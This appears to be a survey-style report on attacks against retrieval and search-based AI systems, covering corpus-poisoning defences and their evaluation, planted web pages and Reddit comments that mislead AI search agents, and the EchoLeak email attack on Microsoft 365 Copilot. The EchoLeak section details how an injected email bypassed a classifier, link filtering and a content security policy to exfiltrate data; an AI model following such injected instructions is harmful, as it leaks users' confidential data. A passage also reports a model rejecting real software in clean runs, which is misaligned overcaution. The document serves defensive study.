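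Two related detectors, the attention-variance filter and D-SCAN, use attention, a measure of how heavily the model draws on each part of its input. Kumar and Sahaym found published false-positive rates between 5% and 45% for the attention-variance filter, and the upper end would make it impractical for most systems. In D-SCAN's test data, the poisoned texts had 119–162 words while every genuine passage had exactly 100. Word count alone separated them almost perfectly, so the evaluation can't show that attention adds anything.

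### RAGuard removes passages one at a time

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) combines two layers of defence. The first trains the retriever on pairs of genuine passages and falsified rewrites, so that it learns to rank the rewrites lower. The second tests how the answer changes when the system leaves out each retrieved passage in turn.

For passage i, let sᵢ be the similarity between the answer from all the passages and the answer without i. Let ΔHᵢ be the amount by which the model's uncertainty falls when the system leaves i out. The passage's score is

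Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

The system removes the passage with the highest score. If one planted passage makes the assistant answer 400 euros, leaving it out changes the answer to 150, so the passage gets a high score. If two planted passages both say 400, leaving out either one changes nothing, so both get low scores. The method therefore works against a single false passage but misses several that agree. It can also make answers worse when there is no attack, because a genuine passage gets a high score if it is the only one that contains the answer.

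In the test on Natural Questions, the researchers falsified 10% of the passages. They counted an attack as successful when a falsified passage ranked above the genuine one and misled the model. The success rate was 10.1% with an ordinary retriever and 7.2% with the trained one. Adding the second layer reduced it to zero in every configuration they tested. The loss in retrieval was small at this level of poisoning. When they falsified 30% of the passages, the share of questions for which the right passage reached the model fell from 31.8% to 27.4%.

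The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Each condition had between 33 and 190 questions open to attack, and even zero successes in 190 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 1.6%. Kumar and colleagues used fairly mild rewrites and didn't test PoisonedRAG's texts. They had written software to test attacks that use several passages together but hadn't run the experiment. The second layer needs six model calls per question when the system retrieves five passages.

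### Cordon-MAS keeps documents away from the answering model

A model can identify a conflict between its sources and still repeat the false claim. Yu and colleagues told a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information, which cut the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%. In some of the attacks that still succeeded, the model's written reasoning had identified the contradiction. Dahal and Xiong found that a similar warning backfired with Llama-3-8B, raising endorsements of the false answer on HotpotQA from 35 to 61 out of 100.

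Cordon-MAS therefore never shows the documents to the model that writes the answer. It divides the work among four components:

- The extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns each into short structured claims, such as "Berlin hotel limit, is, 400 euros", with a note of the source.
- The auditor compares the claims without seeing the documents and rejects risky ones.
- The gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
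- The synthesiser writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

The auditor gives each claim a risk score

R = I × (1 − S)

where I measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects anything above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails. If half of the related claims agree with it, the score falls to 0.45 and it passes.

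Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS on five question collections, using poisoned texts that a trained generator had written to survive rewording and re-ranking. On average, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Cordon-MAS, compared with 27.5% against the undefended system and 14.3% against RobustRAG. The results for Cordon-MAS were less stable on the SciFact collection of scientific claims, where the attack success rate was 2.0% in the main run but 26.5% in a second run with a different random sample.

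Most of the protection seems to come from comparing sources rather than from separating the documents from the final model. When the researchers removed the auditor, the average attack success rate rose from 6% to 41%, even though the synthesiser still saw only structured claims. The separation removes persuasive wording and hidden commands, but the extractor can still pass on a false figure as a claim. CaMeL applies a related restriction to agents with tools, where the danger is a command rather than a false fact.

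Attackers can exploit the comparison by planting documents that support one another. Claims from such documents passed the auditor 70.3% of the time, and 63.3% of these attacks got through the whole system. Cordon-MAS also did worse against five CorruptRAG-style texts that all presented the false claim as a correction. This attack succeeded on 26% of SciFact questions, compared with 62% without the defence.

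When there was no attack, Cordon-MAS answered 60% of questions and declined the rest. The undefended system answered every question but made more mistakes, so it got only slightly more of them right, about 53% compared with 49% for Cordon-MAS. Someone who checks drug doses would probably prefer a refusal to an error, but a company might find a travel assistant unusable if it declined two questions in five. Cordon-MAS also took 2.2 times as long per question and cost 2.8 times as much.

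### Many attacks against many defences

Most of these evaluations test one new defence against one or two attacks. RAG Security Bench (2025), from several of the researchers behind CorruptRAG, tests seven defences against 13 attacks. Rai summarises its finding as broad vulnerability across RAG designs, and Kumar and Sahaym quote its conclusion that detectors that examine a text's content have "negligible impact" on optimised attacks. The benchmark also reports false-positive rates, but its poisoned texts contain the exact target question. The second of the October 2026 audits shows why this matters.

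### Defences can cause new errors, and the scoring can hide them

The attack success rate falls when a defence stops an attack, but the total doesn't show whether the same defence also caused new failures. Dahal and Xiong therefore recorded four answers for every question, with and without poisoned texts and with and without the defence. If P is the share of questions on which the defence removes the false answer and J is the share on which it introduces it, the net reduction is

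N = P − J

On HotpotQA with one planted text, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so the total did not change. This count used the same text matching as PoisonedRAG's evaluation, which treats any mention of the false answer as a success for the attacker. When the researchers read all 40 cases, they confirmed 16 of the 20 apparent improvements but only six of the 20 apparent new failures. In the other 14, the response mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected it.

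The defence therefore caused some real failures, but simple text matching greatly overcounted them. The table compares the two scoring rules on the same responses, with one planted text per question and 100 questions per collection.

| Defence | HotpotQA: false answer appears | HotpotQA: judged endorsement | Natural Questions: false answer appears | Natural Questions: judged endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
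| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| Keyword vote | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Warning in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG looks useless when scored by text matching but is clearly the best defence when scored by endorsement. The judging model wasn't fully reliable either. In a check of 95 responses, it gave a definite verdict on 69, and 64 of these matched the human reviewers' verdicts. It also gave no definite verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct, so the study doesn't show how many correct answers are lost by using TrustRAG.

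Small software errors can affect results as much as the scoring rule. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's program saved only the first line of the keyword vote's final response. With one planted text on HotpotQA, the false answer appeared in 23 of 100 responses. After the correction, it appeared in 60, the same as with no defence.

The number of planted texts had the largest effect on detectors that examine retrieval scores. One such detector looks for an unusual gap between scores, which appears when a single planted text scores far above the genuine ones. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of 60 responses containing the false answer when there was one planted text, but none of 96 when there were five, because the planted texts filled every retrieval slot and left no unusual gap between the scores. The same happened with another model, Mistral-7B.

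### Some filters recognise how the test texts were written

Each black-box PoisonedRAG text starts with the target question, which a filter can easily detect but an attacker could leave out. Kumar and Sahaym checked 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight used poisoned texts that contained the question, five used texts with another giveaway, such as an unusual length or a repeated passage, and two used texts with neither. The other six didn't publish enough detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 didn't report a false-positive rate at the setting they recommended.

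The researchers then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's original texts and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them. A filter by Cheng and colleagues (2025), also called RAGuard but unrelated to the two-layer system, missed 19.1% of the texts with the question and 76.3% without it. The researchers also built a trivial detector that mainly checks whether a passage contains the user's exact question. It missed none of the original texts but 88.2% of the edited ones. A filter that does well on the original texts may therefore be doing little more than checking for the question.

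TrustRAG's first stage looks for similar passages, so it was less sensitive to this change and missed only 7.0% of the edited texts. But on a medical collection where planted texts were shorter than genuine ones, the share it missed rose from zero to 82.7% when the researchers padded the planted texts to a normal length with shuffled words.

The paper's title refers to another gap, between ranking texts by suspicion and deciding which to block. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned text a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On the padded medical texts, Kumar and Sahaym's own detector still reached 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at the threshold it used in practice. Nearly all their scores had fallen below the threshold, though most were still higher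 than those of genuine passages. Lowering the threshold until the detector wrongly removed 5% of genuine passages would have cut the misses to 32.1%. An operator who saw only the AUROC wouldn't know that the filter was missing nearly all the padded texts.

The experiments used only 40 test questions per collection, and the researchers rebuilt most of the defences themselves. Their two signs, the presence of the question and an unusual length, predicted which collections would be easy overall but often failed to predict how a particular defence would do. They don't offer their own detector as a solution, since an attacker who tuned texts against it got 97.7% of them through. Pushkal Kumar, one of the two researchers, also co-wrote the paper on the two-layer RAGuard, which the survey lists among those that report no false-positive rate.

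### Controlling what enters the database

All of these defences start from a set of passages that the attacker has already influenced. RobustRAG and Cordon-MAS also rely on genuine sources outnumbering planted ones, or at least supporting the true answer independently. Whether this holds depends on who can write to the database. One person can create five pages that agree with one another if all staff can edit the travel wiki, but if only the finance team can publish spending limits, the attacker must first compromise someone on that team. A company can also keep incoming mail and public uploads out of the collection used to answer policy questions.

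Records of origin let the system use these distinctions after retrieval. When a document enters the database, the software can attach a verified author or source to every passage taken from it. A vote could then count sources instead of passages, so five pages from one account would have one vote. This depends on how well accounts are checked, because an attacker with five verified identities would still have five votes. Yu and colleagues suggest using information about a source's authority and cryptographic signatures on documents to counter planted texts that agree with each other. A signature shows who published a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether it is true, so an honest mistake by the finance team would pass.

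Records of origin also help after an attack. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, two tracing methods from 2025 and 2026, try to identify which texts in the database caused a wrong answer. The company can then withdraw those texts and check what else came from the same source. Deleting the wiki page may not be enough, because the retriever searches an index that stores its own vectors and often its own copies of the passages. The company must also remove those entries or rebuild the index, and find other copies, such as summaries or notes an assistant saved from the page.

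Dahal and Xiong's experiments suggest that removing all the planted passages usually eliminates the false answer. On Natural Questions with five planted passages, the attack introduced the false answer on 90 of 100 questions. When the researchers took the planted passages out of the model's input, the false answer disappeared in 87 of those 90 cases. They didn't retrieve replacements, so the model often had nothing left to read. Rebuilding the index would let the retriever find the genuine documents that the planted ones had displaced.

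## Web pages written to change what AI search tools say

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a false article about himself and posted it on his personal website. It named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a made-up championship in South Dakota. His rivals in the article included invented people and real journalists who had agreed to appear. Within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

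A company can limit who edits its travel policy, but anyone can publish on the open web, which AI search tools use as their knowledge database. Germain therefore didn't need access to anyone's files. He only needed a search engine to return his page, and his choice of topic made that easy. According to Google figures cited in Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, practically nobody searches for that topic, so hardly anyone else had a reason to write about it.

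### How one page can supply the whole answer

A false page that is the only one covering a user's question doesn't have to compete with hundreds of others for a place in the search results, or with true pages beside it once it appears there. PoisonedRAG needed five planted passages to fill the five places in a retriever's results, whereas Germain could dominate a topic no other page covered with just one. The model is also unlikely to have learned anything in training that contradicts a claim on such a topic.

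Researchers call a topic with little reliable coverage a data void. Data voids are common for small businesses, new products, local officials and private individuals, and a false claim about any of these could do real damage.

An attacker can also succeed against real competition, but it takes more work. In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer report invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices, as Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. Marketers use the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for writing pages for AI tools to find and cite. Much of it is ordinary advertising for real products, which makes the dishonest kind harder to spot.

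### Comments added to pages that search engines already return

An attacker can add a comment to a page that already appears in search results instead of getting a new page into them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. A deep-research agent answers a question by running many searches and writing a report with citations. The attacker can't predict those searches, but they often lead to the same few Reddit threads and other pages that the public can edit.

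The researchers ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, through three open-source agents. Pages from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook made up 17–23% of the addresses the agents retrieved. For each agent, at least one of these pages came up for more than one question in at least ten of the 11 groups. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions.

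For the attack, they picked the most frequently retrieved public page in each group and added about 13 words promoting something that doesn't exist. They changed only the copy that their own software passed to the agent, so nothing false appeared on the real web. In one run, an agent asked about Mexican food in Austin "highly recommended" a made-up restaurant, with a Reddit thread as its source.

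The attack succeeds if the agent receives the altered text (event E) and its report then names the invented product or business (event M). The agents never named it without receiving the text, so

Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M given E)

For the agent Co-STORM this gives 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307.

| Agent | Received the planted text | Named the invention, when it received the text | Named the invention, all runs |
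|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract highlights 38–51%, which matches the middle column, but the last column better shows an attacker's overall chance of success.

These agents normally see only a search engine's roughly 25-word summary of a Reddit thread, so 13 extra words stand out. The researchers also gave the agents full threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text was then at most 4% of everything retrieved, but agents that received it still named the invention in 30–53% of runs.

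How often the attack worked also depended on the topic. When the agents received the planted text, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. In a separate test of 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM received the planted text 99 times and named a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total.

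All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. The simulation also assumed that the planted words would appear in the search summary and that moderators wouldn't delete them first. The researchers didn't attack commercial agents, because that would have meant posting falsehoods on the live web, but they counted how often those agents cited public-contribution sites. Such sites made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% from OpenAI's agent, so the two products probably differ a good deal in how exposed they are to this attack.

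### Several sources that appear to agree

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested what kind of false evidence works best. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each inviting a product or service recommendation. Software between the model and the search engine replaced up to three of the ten results with planted ones. Each model answered every question once without an attack and once under each of six attacks, for a total of 308 runs per model. The table gives the share of attacked runs in which the final answer recommended the attacker's choice.

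| What the attacker planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| False evidence hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0% |
| A false claim in the search summary only | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0% |
| One page that poses as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% | 2.3% |
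| A fake institution, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% | 2.3% |

The overall success rate depended heavily on the model, ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most successful attacks gave no orders and only faked authority or agreement between sources. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of the agreeing pages rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source or changing its position in the results had almost no effect. One attacker had written all the agreeing pages, as in the attacks that defeat RobustRAG's vote, so they didn't provide the good evidence that agreement between independent sources normally does.

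A low score in this test doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also asked for "skills", add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, for the agent framework OpenClaw. With three planted pages in the results, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a nonexistent skill in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended one, but with clean results it gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases. In eight of them it rejected OpenClaw or its skills, which are real. GPT-5.4-mini had run few searches in the main test, which suggests that it relied on its training data. That would help with familiar products and much less with new ones.

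Bi and colleagues tested ten newer agents on a longer search, in which each agent saw only page titles and addresses until it opened a page. They collected 72,039 real web pages, added 770 false ones promoting invented brands, and asked the agents 120 shopping questions. The false pages came in three versions. The simplest made a bare claim in something like a personal post, the second put the claim in a buying guide or ranking, and the third added ratings, certificates and test reports.

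When the agent saw the invented brand, it recommended that brand in 43% of runs with the plain version, 48% with the second and 51% with the third. These figures are averages of the published rates for the ten models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 30% to 52%, but not every model followed this order. Qwen3.8-27B did worst on the second version.

These rates are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues, partly because Bi and colleagues left out runs in which the agent never encountered the brand and counted even "worth considering" as a recommendation. Answers to shopping questions may also list more options than answers to legal or medical questions.

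A warning about unreliable pages lowered the three rates to 28.6%, 36.3% and 38.6%. It also raised the share of runs in which an agent looked for independent evidence about the brand and opened a new, genuine page, from about 2% to 17%. This share was the same for all three versions, so the more elaborate pages didn't succeed by discouraging checks. Across all ten warned agents, an agent visibly accepted the brand and then found independent evidence in only 23 runs, and it dropped the brand in 17 of them. Finding such evidence therefore seems to help, but agents rarely look for it once they have accepted a claim. The warning also increased token use by about a quarter.

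Both studies placed the false pages where the agents' searches could find them, so neither measures how hard it is to get a page into a live search engine's results.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, a figure cited by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Few people read the sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the American Sunlight Project suspected the sites were really aimed at chatbots. Critics call this "LLM grooming", the mass publication of falsehoods so that language models will pick them up in training or through search.

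In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. It had tested them on 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to The Decoder.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a far lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

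Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was known to have spread. Alyukov and colleagues used five questions from NewsGuard, five of their own about very specific claims in Pravda articles, and three about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked. The NewsGuard questions produced 14 of the 34 Pravda citations, the specific ones produced the other 20, and those about well-known falsehoods produced none.

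As an invented example, suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood 30% of the time when asked about a subject that only Pravda sites cover, and never otherwise. It would repeat falsehoods in 30% of its answers on a test made up entirely of such questions, but in 5% on a test where they were one question in six. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users get a false answer, because nobody knows how often they ask such questions.

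The mix of questions can't explain the whole gap, since ten of the 13 in the later study were also narrow. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and that it didn't publish its full questions or scoring rules. The chatbots and dates differed too. Results also varied among the questions taken from NewsGuard. According to *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to the study, no chatbot cited a Pravda site when asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot also rejected that claim in an informal retest described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

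Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, rather than deliberate grooming, account for most of what they saw. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of question. The narrower pattern they found is reasonable evidence against a broad effect on what models learn in training, but weaker evidence against manipulation through search, which should work best on the narrow questions where the citations appeared. A Lawfare article argues that propagandists exploit data voids on purpose, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially. Germain's page was a deliberate falsehood that worked because of a void, so both explanations can be true.

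Seventeen of the 21 answers in the study that supported a falsehood did so without using a Pravda link. Gemini gave false answers most often, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Some of the errors may therefore have come from other websites, training data or hallucination rather than from the network.

### Pages that contain commands

Other pages carry indirect prompt injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found them on thousands of pages, most generated from a fairly small set of templates.

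Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known attacks of this kind. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This percentage doesn't show how many cases there were, and changes in which pages the archive contained could account for part of the increase.

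Most of the people writing these pages seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks, according to the extracts from Google's post in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages contained instructions for an agent to delete every file on the user's computer, but Google thought this simple command was unlikely to work. The security company Forcepoint was somewhat more worried. It also found no sophisticated campaign, but it saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. This evidence is suggestive at best, because pranksters can copy templates too.

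Forcepoint and another security company, Zscaler, also found pages that tried to make agents carry out fraudulent payments. The motive is clearer than in a prank, but a scan can show only how many such commands were published, not whether they caused harm. A victim loses money only if an agent with access to a payment method opens the page and obeys the command, and no later check stops the transaction.

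The experiments give mixed evidence on how often an agent would obey. Hidden commands almost never worked in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but those commands only asked for a product recommendation. The restructuring email that OpenAI described worked half the time in its test. The damage also depends on the agent's privileges, as Help Net Security notes in its coverage of Forcepoint's work.

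### Replies and countermeasures

By 15 May 2026, Google had changed its search spam policies to say that they also apply to "generative AI responses in Google Search" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). The change followed the BBC's investigation, but Google said it only clarified rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. The policy gives Google clear grounds to act against a page like Germain's once it notices the page, but that may come late, since his claim reached the chatbots within a day.

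Google says it protects Gemini against injected commands in several layers, including training the model to resist them, using separate models to detect malicious instructions, and building safeguards into the surrounding software.

Filters for odd-looking text don't help much against false claims. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested three detectors that measure how predictable a text is, a method that can catch the jumbled words used in some database attacks. The best had an AUROC of only 0.675. The planted comments were more fluent than real Reddit posts, so filtering out the least fluent text would have removed real users' posts first.

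Excluding public-contribution sites stopped the comment attack completely. It lowered the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the researchers doubt that the score reflects the loss of first-hand experience. An operator could reasonably exclude such sites for medical questions and keep them for questions about restaurants. Excluding them wouldn't have stopped Germain, who used his own website.

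The people who run the sites can also act. After a draft of the Cornell Tech paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that the forum was already a target and changed how they moderated it.

To address data voids, Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn users when a question has little reliable coverage, and pass that warning to the chatbots that rely on them. They also suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill the gaps. Chen and colleagues want search tools to trace where claims come from and check whether sources that agree are independent. Such a check might have caught the fake reviews of Apollo-9 if they shared an origin. Germain's article had no second source to compare it with, so a careful tool could only have told the user that the claim came from one page, written by the man it praised.

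## EchoLeak, an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot expose company data

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, warned Microsoft that one email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential company data. The recipient didn't have to click a link or even open the email. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft had fixed it by the time Aim published the details on 11 June 2025.

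The EchoLeak email made Copilot's answer send data out of the company, whereas a false web page misleads the person who reads the answer. The employee might have noticed only what looked like a broken image.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Only employees can use a company's Copilot, so an outsider can't ask it for secrets. But Copilot searches employees' mailboxes, and anyone can email an employee. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the Aim team used this opening to build a complete data-theft attack that bypassed a series of safeguards.

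The email first had to reach the mailbox and come up in a search. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that ordinary mail filters would deliver it because it was plain text with no malicious attachment. Retrieval was harder because Aim, unlike the PoisonedRAG attacker, couldn't know what question would be asked. The team therefore wrote one long email covering many everyday workplace subjects. Retrieval systems often split a long text into pieces and give each piece its own vector, so different parts of the email could match different questions. Copilot did retrieve it for questions on various topics. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but Ravia gives no success rate.

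Microsoft had a classifier meant to block prompt injections before they reached the model. It relied on injections looking different from normal business mail, but this email got past it by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. The restructuring email that OpenAI described also looked like normal business mail. Ravia adds that developers have few realistic examples of injections to train such classifiers on.

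The model then received the email in the same input as the employee's question and the company's internal documents. Copilot's design relied on the model using retrieved text only as information. But the email contained an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information elsewhere in the input, and the model, then OpenAI's GPT-4, followed it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He regards it as the clearest warning sign in the attack, since an outside email has no good reason to direct the use of internal data. His team also developed guardrails to detect such violations, so he has a stake in this view.

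Copilot could not email the secret to the attacker, but it could write a web address. An address can contain extra text after the name of the site, and the site's owner can record every address that visitors request. The model therefore put the secret into an address on the attacker's site and included that address in its answer. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove external links from answers before employees saw them. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed other forms that the display also accepted.

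At this stage the employee still had to click the link. The researchers removed that step by having the model present the address as the location of an image. Browsers automatically request an image's address to load it, and that request delivers the secret even if no image exists.

Microsoft also had a safeguard here, a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load material. Copilot's list excluded the attacker's site but included Microsoft's own sites, and one Teams service on those sites would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Microsoft, as the policy allowed, but the policy did not stop Microsoft's service from then contacting the attacker. The researchers had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site.

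Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the employee to the strange email. But the email included a request not to mention it, with a business reason, and the model complied with this too. Showing sources is a weak safeguard when an attacker can mislead the model that chooses which sources to name.

The safeguards also overlapped less than you might expect from how many there were. Even if the content security policy had worked, the attacker could still have used the version of the attack that required a single click.

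### Why permissions did not prevent the theft

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" when the victim doesn't have to do anything with the attacker's material. The employee still had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. The attacker couldn't choose when this happened or what other information Copilot would have at that point.

That limited the loss from any one answer to what was in the model's input at the time. Ravia lists this input as the chat history, the documents Copilot had retrieved and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The loss could still be serious. If an employee had discussed a planned takeover earlier in the chat, the plan could leak when they later asked about parental leave.

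Limiting Copilot to what the employee may open didn't help, because that can include sensitive content, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* pointed out. The permission checks worked correctly throughout the attack, since Copilot was working under the account of an employee who was entitled to see the documents. The checks didn't cover whose text was directing the model.

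This made Copilot a confused deputy, a program that misuses authority it holds for someone else. David C had warned of this danger. Copilot had the right to read the company's files on the employee's behalf, and the email got it to use that right for the attacker, who had no such right. Ravia compares this to an older kind of attack, in which a program without privileges gets a privileged one to open restricted files for it. Programmers can often prevent the older kind by making the privileged program check whom it is acting for. This is much harder with a language model, which keeps no reliable record of which text led to which part of its answer.

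Tighter permissions would reduce the damage, since the model can't leak a file that the employee can't open. But they wouldn't prevent this kind of theft altogether, because employees need access to some confidential material to do their jobs.

Reddy and Gujral therefore suggest that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside email only when the employee asks for it. They argue that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", but in their table of defences they mark this measure as unable to stop the final automatic leak. This may be because an employee who asks for a summary of recent mail would still let the attacker's email in. The table is theoretical, as they didn't reproduce the attack or test any defence. The rule would also make Copilot less useful to people who work mainly with customers and suppliers.

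### The earlier case of Slack AI

The security company PromptArmor had found a similar weakness in Slack, the workplace chat service, in August 2024. Slack AI answers questions by searching the public and private channels that a user can read. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack in which someone who can't read a private channel posts instructions in a public one.

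In the example, the private channel contains an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. The key's owner later asks Slack AI about it, and the search finds both the private message with the key and the attacker's public post. Willison (2024) explains in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that Slack AI could then show the owner a link with the key in its address. Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker.

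Like Copilot, Slack AI was a confused deputy, since it used the owner's access to the private channel for someone who had none. The attack was harder to carry out than EchoLeak because it needed a click and, according to SC Media, the attacker had to belong to the victim's Slack workspace. That mostly limited it to dishonest colleagues and people who had taken over a colleague's account, while anyone who knew an employee's email address could have used EchoLeak. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings.

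These cases suggest that EchoLeak is not an entirely new kind of attack. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (a comment on Ravia's article of the same name), calls it an extended version of a theft that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. He calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta", a system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Aim's narrower claim is that no one had previously shown such a theft in a major AI product without some specific action by the user.

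### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had a first fix in April 2025, but more problems appeared in May, and Aim delayed publication until Microsoft had dealt with them. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes through the affected apps, but this failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were too many routes to cover. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, considered five months very long for a flaw of this kind.

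Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked types of link from incoming external content. They also mention new options for keeping external messages out of some of Copilot's answers. Removing links and images closes a particular route, but limiting whose text reaches the model should also help against routes that nobody has found yet.

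Microsoft's entry in the vulnerability register, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5. Both scores reflect an easy attack that requires no account and no action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because it includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk that the attacker could alter data.

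No one has reported a real theft through EchoLeak. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the problem before it affected any customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in June 2025. Microsoft is best placed to search for traces of an attack, but outsiders can't easily confirm that none occurred, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and the attack was designed so that the employee wouldn't notice it.

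### More Copilot leaks in 2026

Researchers later found several more ways to get data out of Microsoft's assistants. The table lists the main ones alongside the two older cases.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Product | What the victim had to do | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | August 2024 | Slack AI | Ask a question and click a link in the answer | The address of the link |
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask a question | An image address that a Teams service fetched |
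| Reprompt | January 2026 | Consumer version of Copilot | Click a genuine Microsoft link | Repeated exchanges with the attacker's server |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a genuine Microsoft link | A request made by Bing |
| ReLeak | December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask a question | Bing, generated documents or a code sandbox |

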